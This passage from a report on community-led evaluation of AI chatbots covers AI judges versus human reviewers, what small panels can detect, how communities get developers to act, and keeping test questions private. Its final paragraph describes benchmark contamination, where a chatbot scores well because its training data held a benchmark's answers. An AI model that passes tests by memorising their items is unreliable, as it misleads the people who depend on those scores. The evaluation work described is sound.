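*Do Androids Dream of Lived Experience?* argues more firmly that even accurate chatbots are "categorically incapable" of replacing people with lived experience. This claim is too strong for scoring answers, because researchers can measure how well an AI judge agrees with people. It is more persuasive for deciding what to test. A current model trained on online complaints about lost forms might well suggest them as a topic, but a developer would still have to ask claimants whether their office loses forms.

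Hamna and colleagues suggest using AI judges for most of the scoring and people for the most important or risky cases. People should also check a random sample of the rest, because if they see only the answers the AI judge flags, they will never find the errors it misses.

### What a small panel can find

All these projects were small. Small panels are good at finding common faults, provided that people recognise them, but poor at ruling out rare ones. If a fault affects one user in ten, the chance that at least one of 26 people encounters it is 1 − 0.9²⁶, or about 94%. With five people it is 41%. If the fault affects one user in a hundred, the chance with 26 people is only 23%.

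A small panel is also poor at measuring how common a fault is. The 194 student reports gave a failure rate of 23%, which would have a margin of error of about six percentage points if the reports were independent. They came from only 25 people, so the true margin is wider. A panel of 26 similar people may also miss a fault that affects only wheelchair users or people who cannot read.

### Who can make a developer act

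A community can find a serious fault but have no way to get it fixed. Ojewale and colleagues say a community needs clear ownership of its data and the standing to act on what it learns. *An Evidence-Based Framework for Patient-Facing Artificial Intelligence Integration in the Emergency Department* proposes that hospitals give community partners formal authority to pause or retire an AI tool. Te Hiku Media's language specialists already have similar power over the station's speech models because the station owns them.

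Most groups will have to rely on others with more power to act on their evaluations. A public agency could refuse to buy a benefits chatbot until it passes a test written by claimants. Zahra and colleagues want policymakers to require a cultural audit before approving a system. The Coalition for Independent Technology Research's *Participatory AI Research Network* (2026) announced a network in July for people who want to do participatory AI research, after more than a hundred had contacted Matias and Price. The network could help small groups publish their results where buyers and journalists will see them.

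Reporting a fault does not guarantee a response. The ACLU's auditors wrote to Allegheny County twice and had received no comment on their findings when they published. Oregon, by contrast, stopped using an algorithm after concerns that it could disproportionately affect Black families. If it worked like the one in Pennsylvania, stopping it may have widened the gap between Black and White families. A group with the power to stop a system therefore needs to know how people would make the decision without it.

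Finally, a group that wants to keep testing a chatbot should not publish all its questions. Zahra and colleagues cite a report by Anthropic that its training data contained most of the question-and-answer pairs from one benchmark. A chatbot can then score well because it has seen the answers. Claimants could publish half of their questions so that developers know what to fix, and keep the other half private to check whether the advice has improved.
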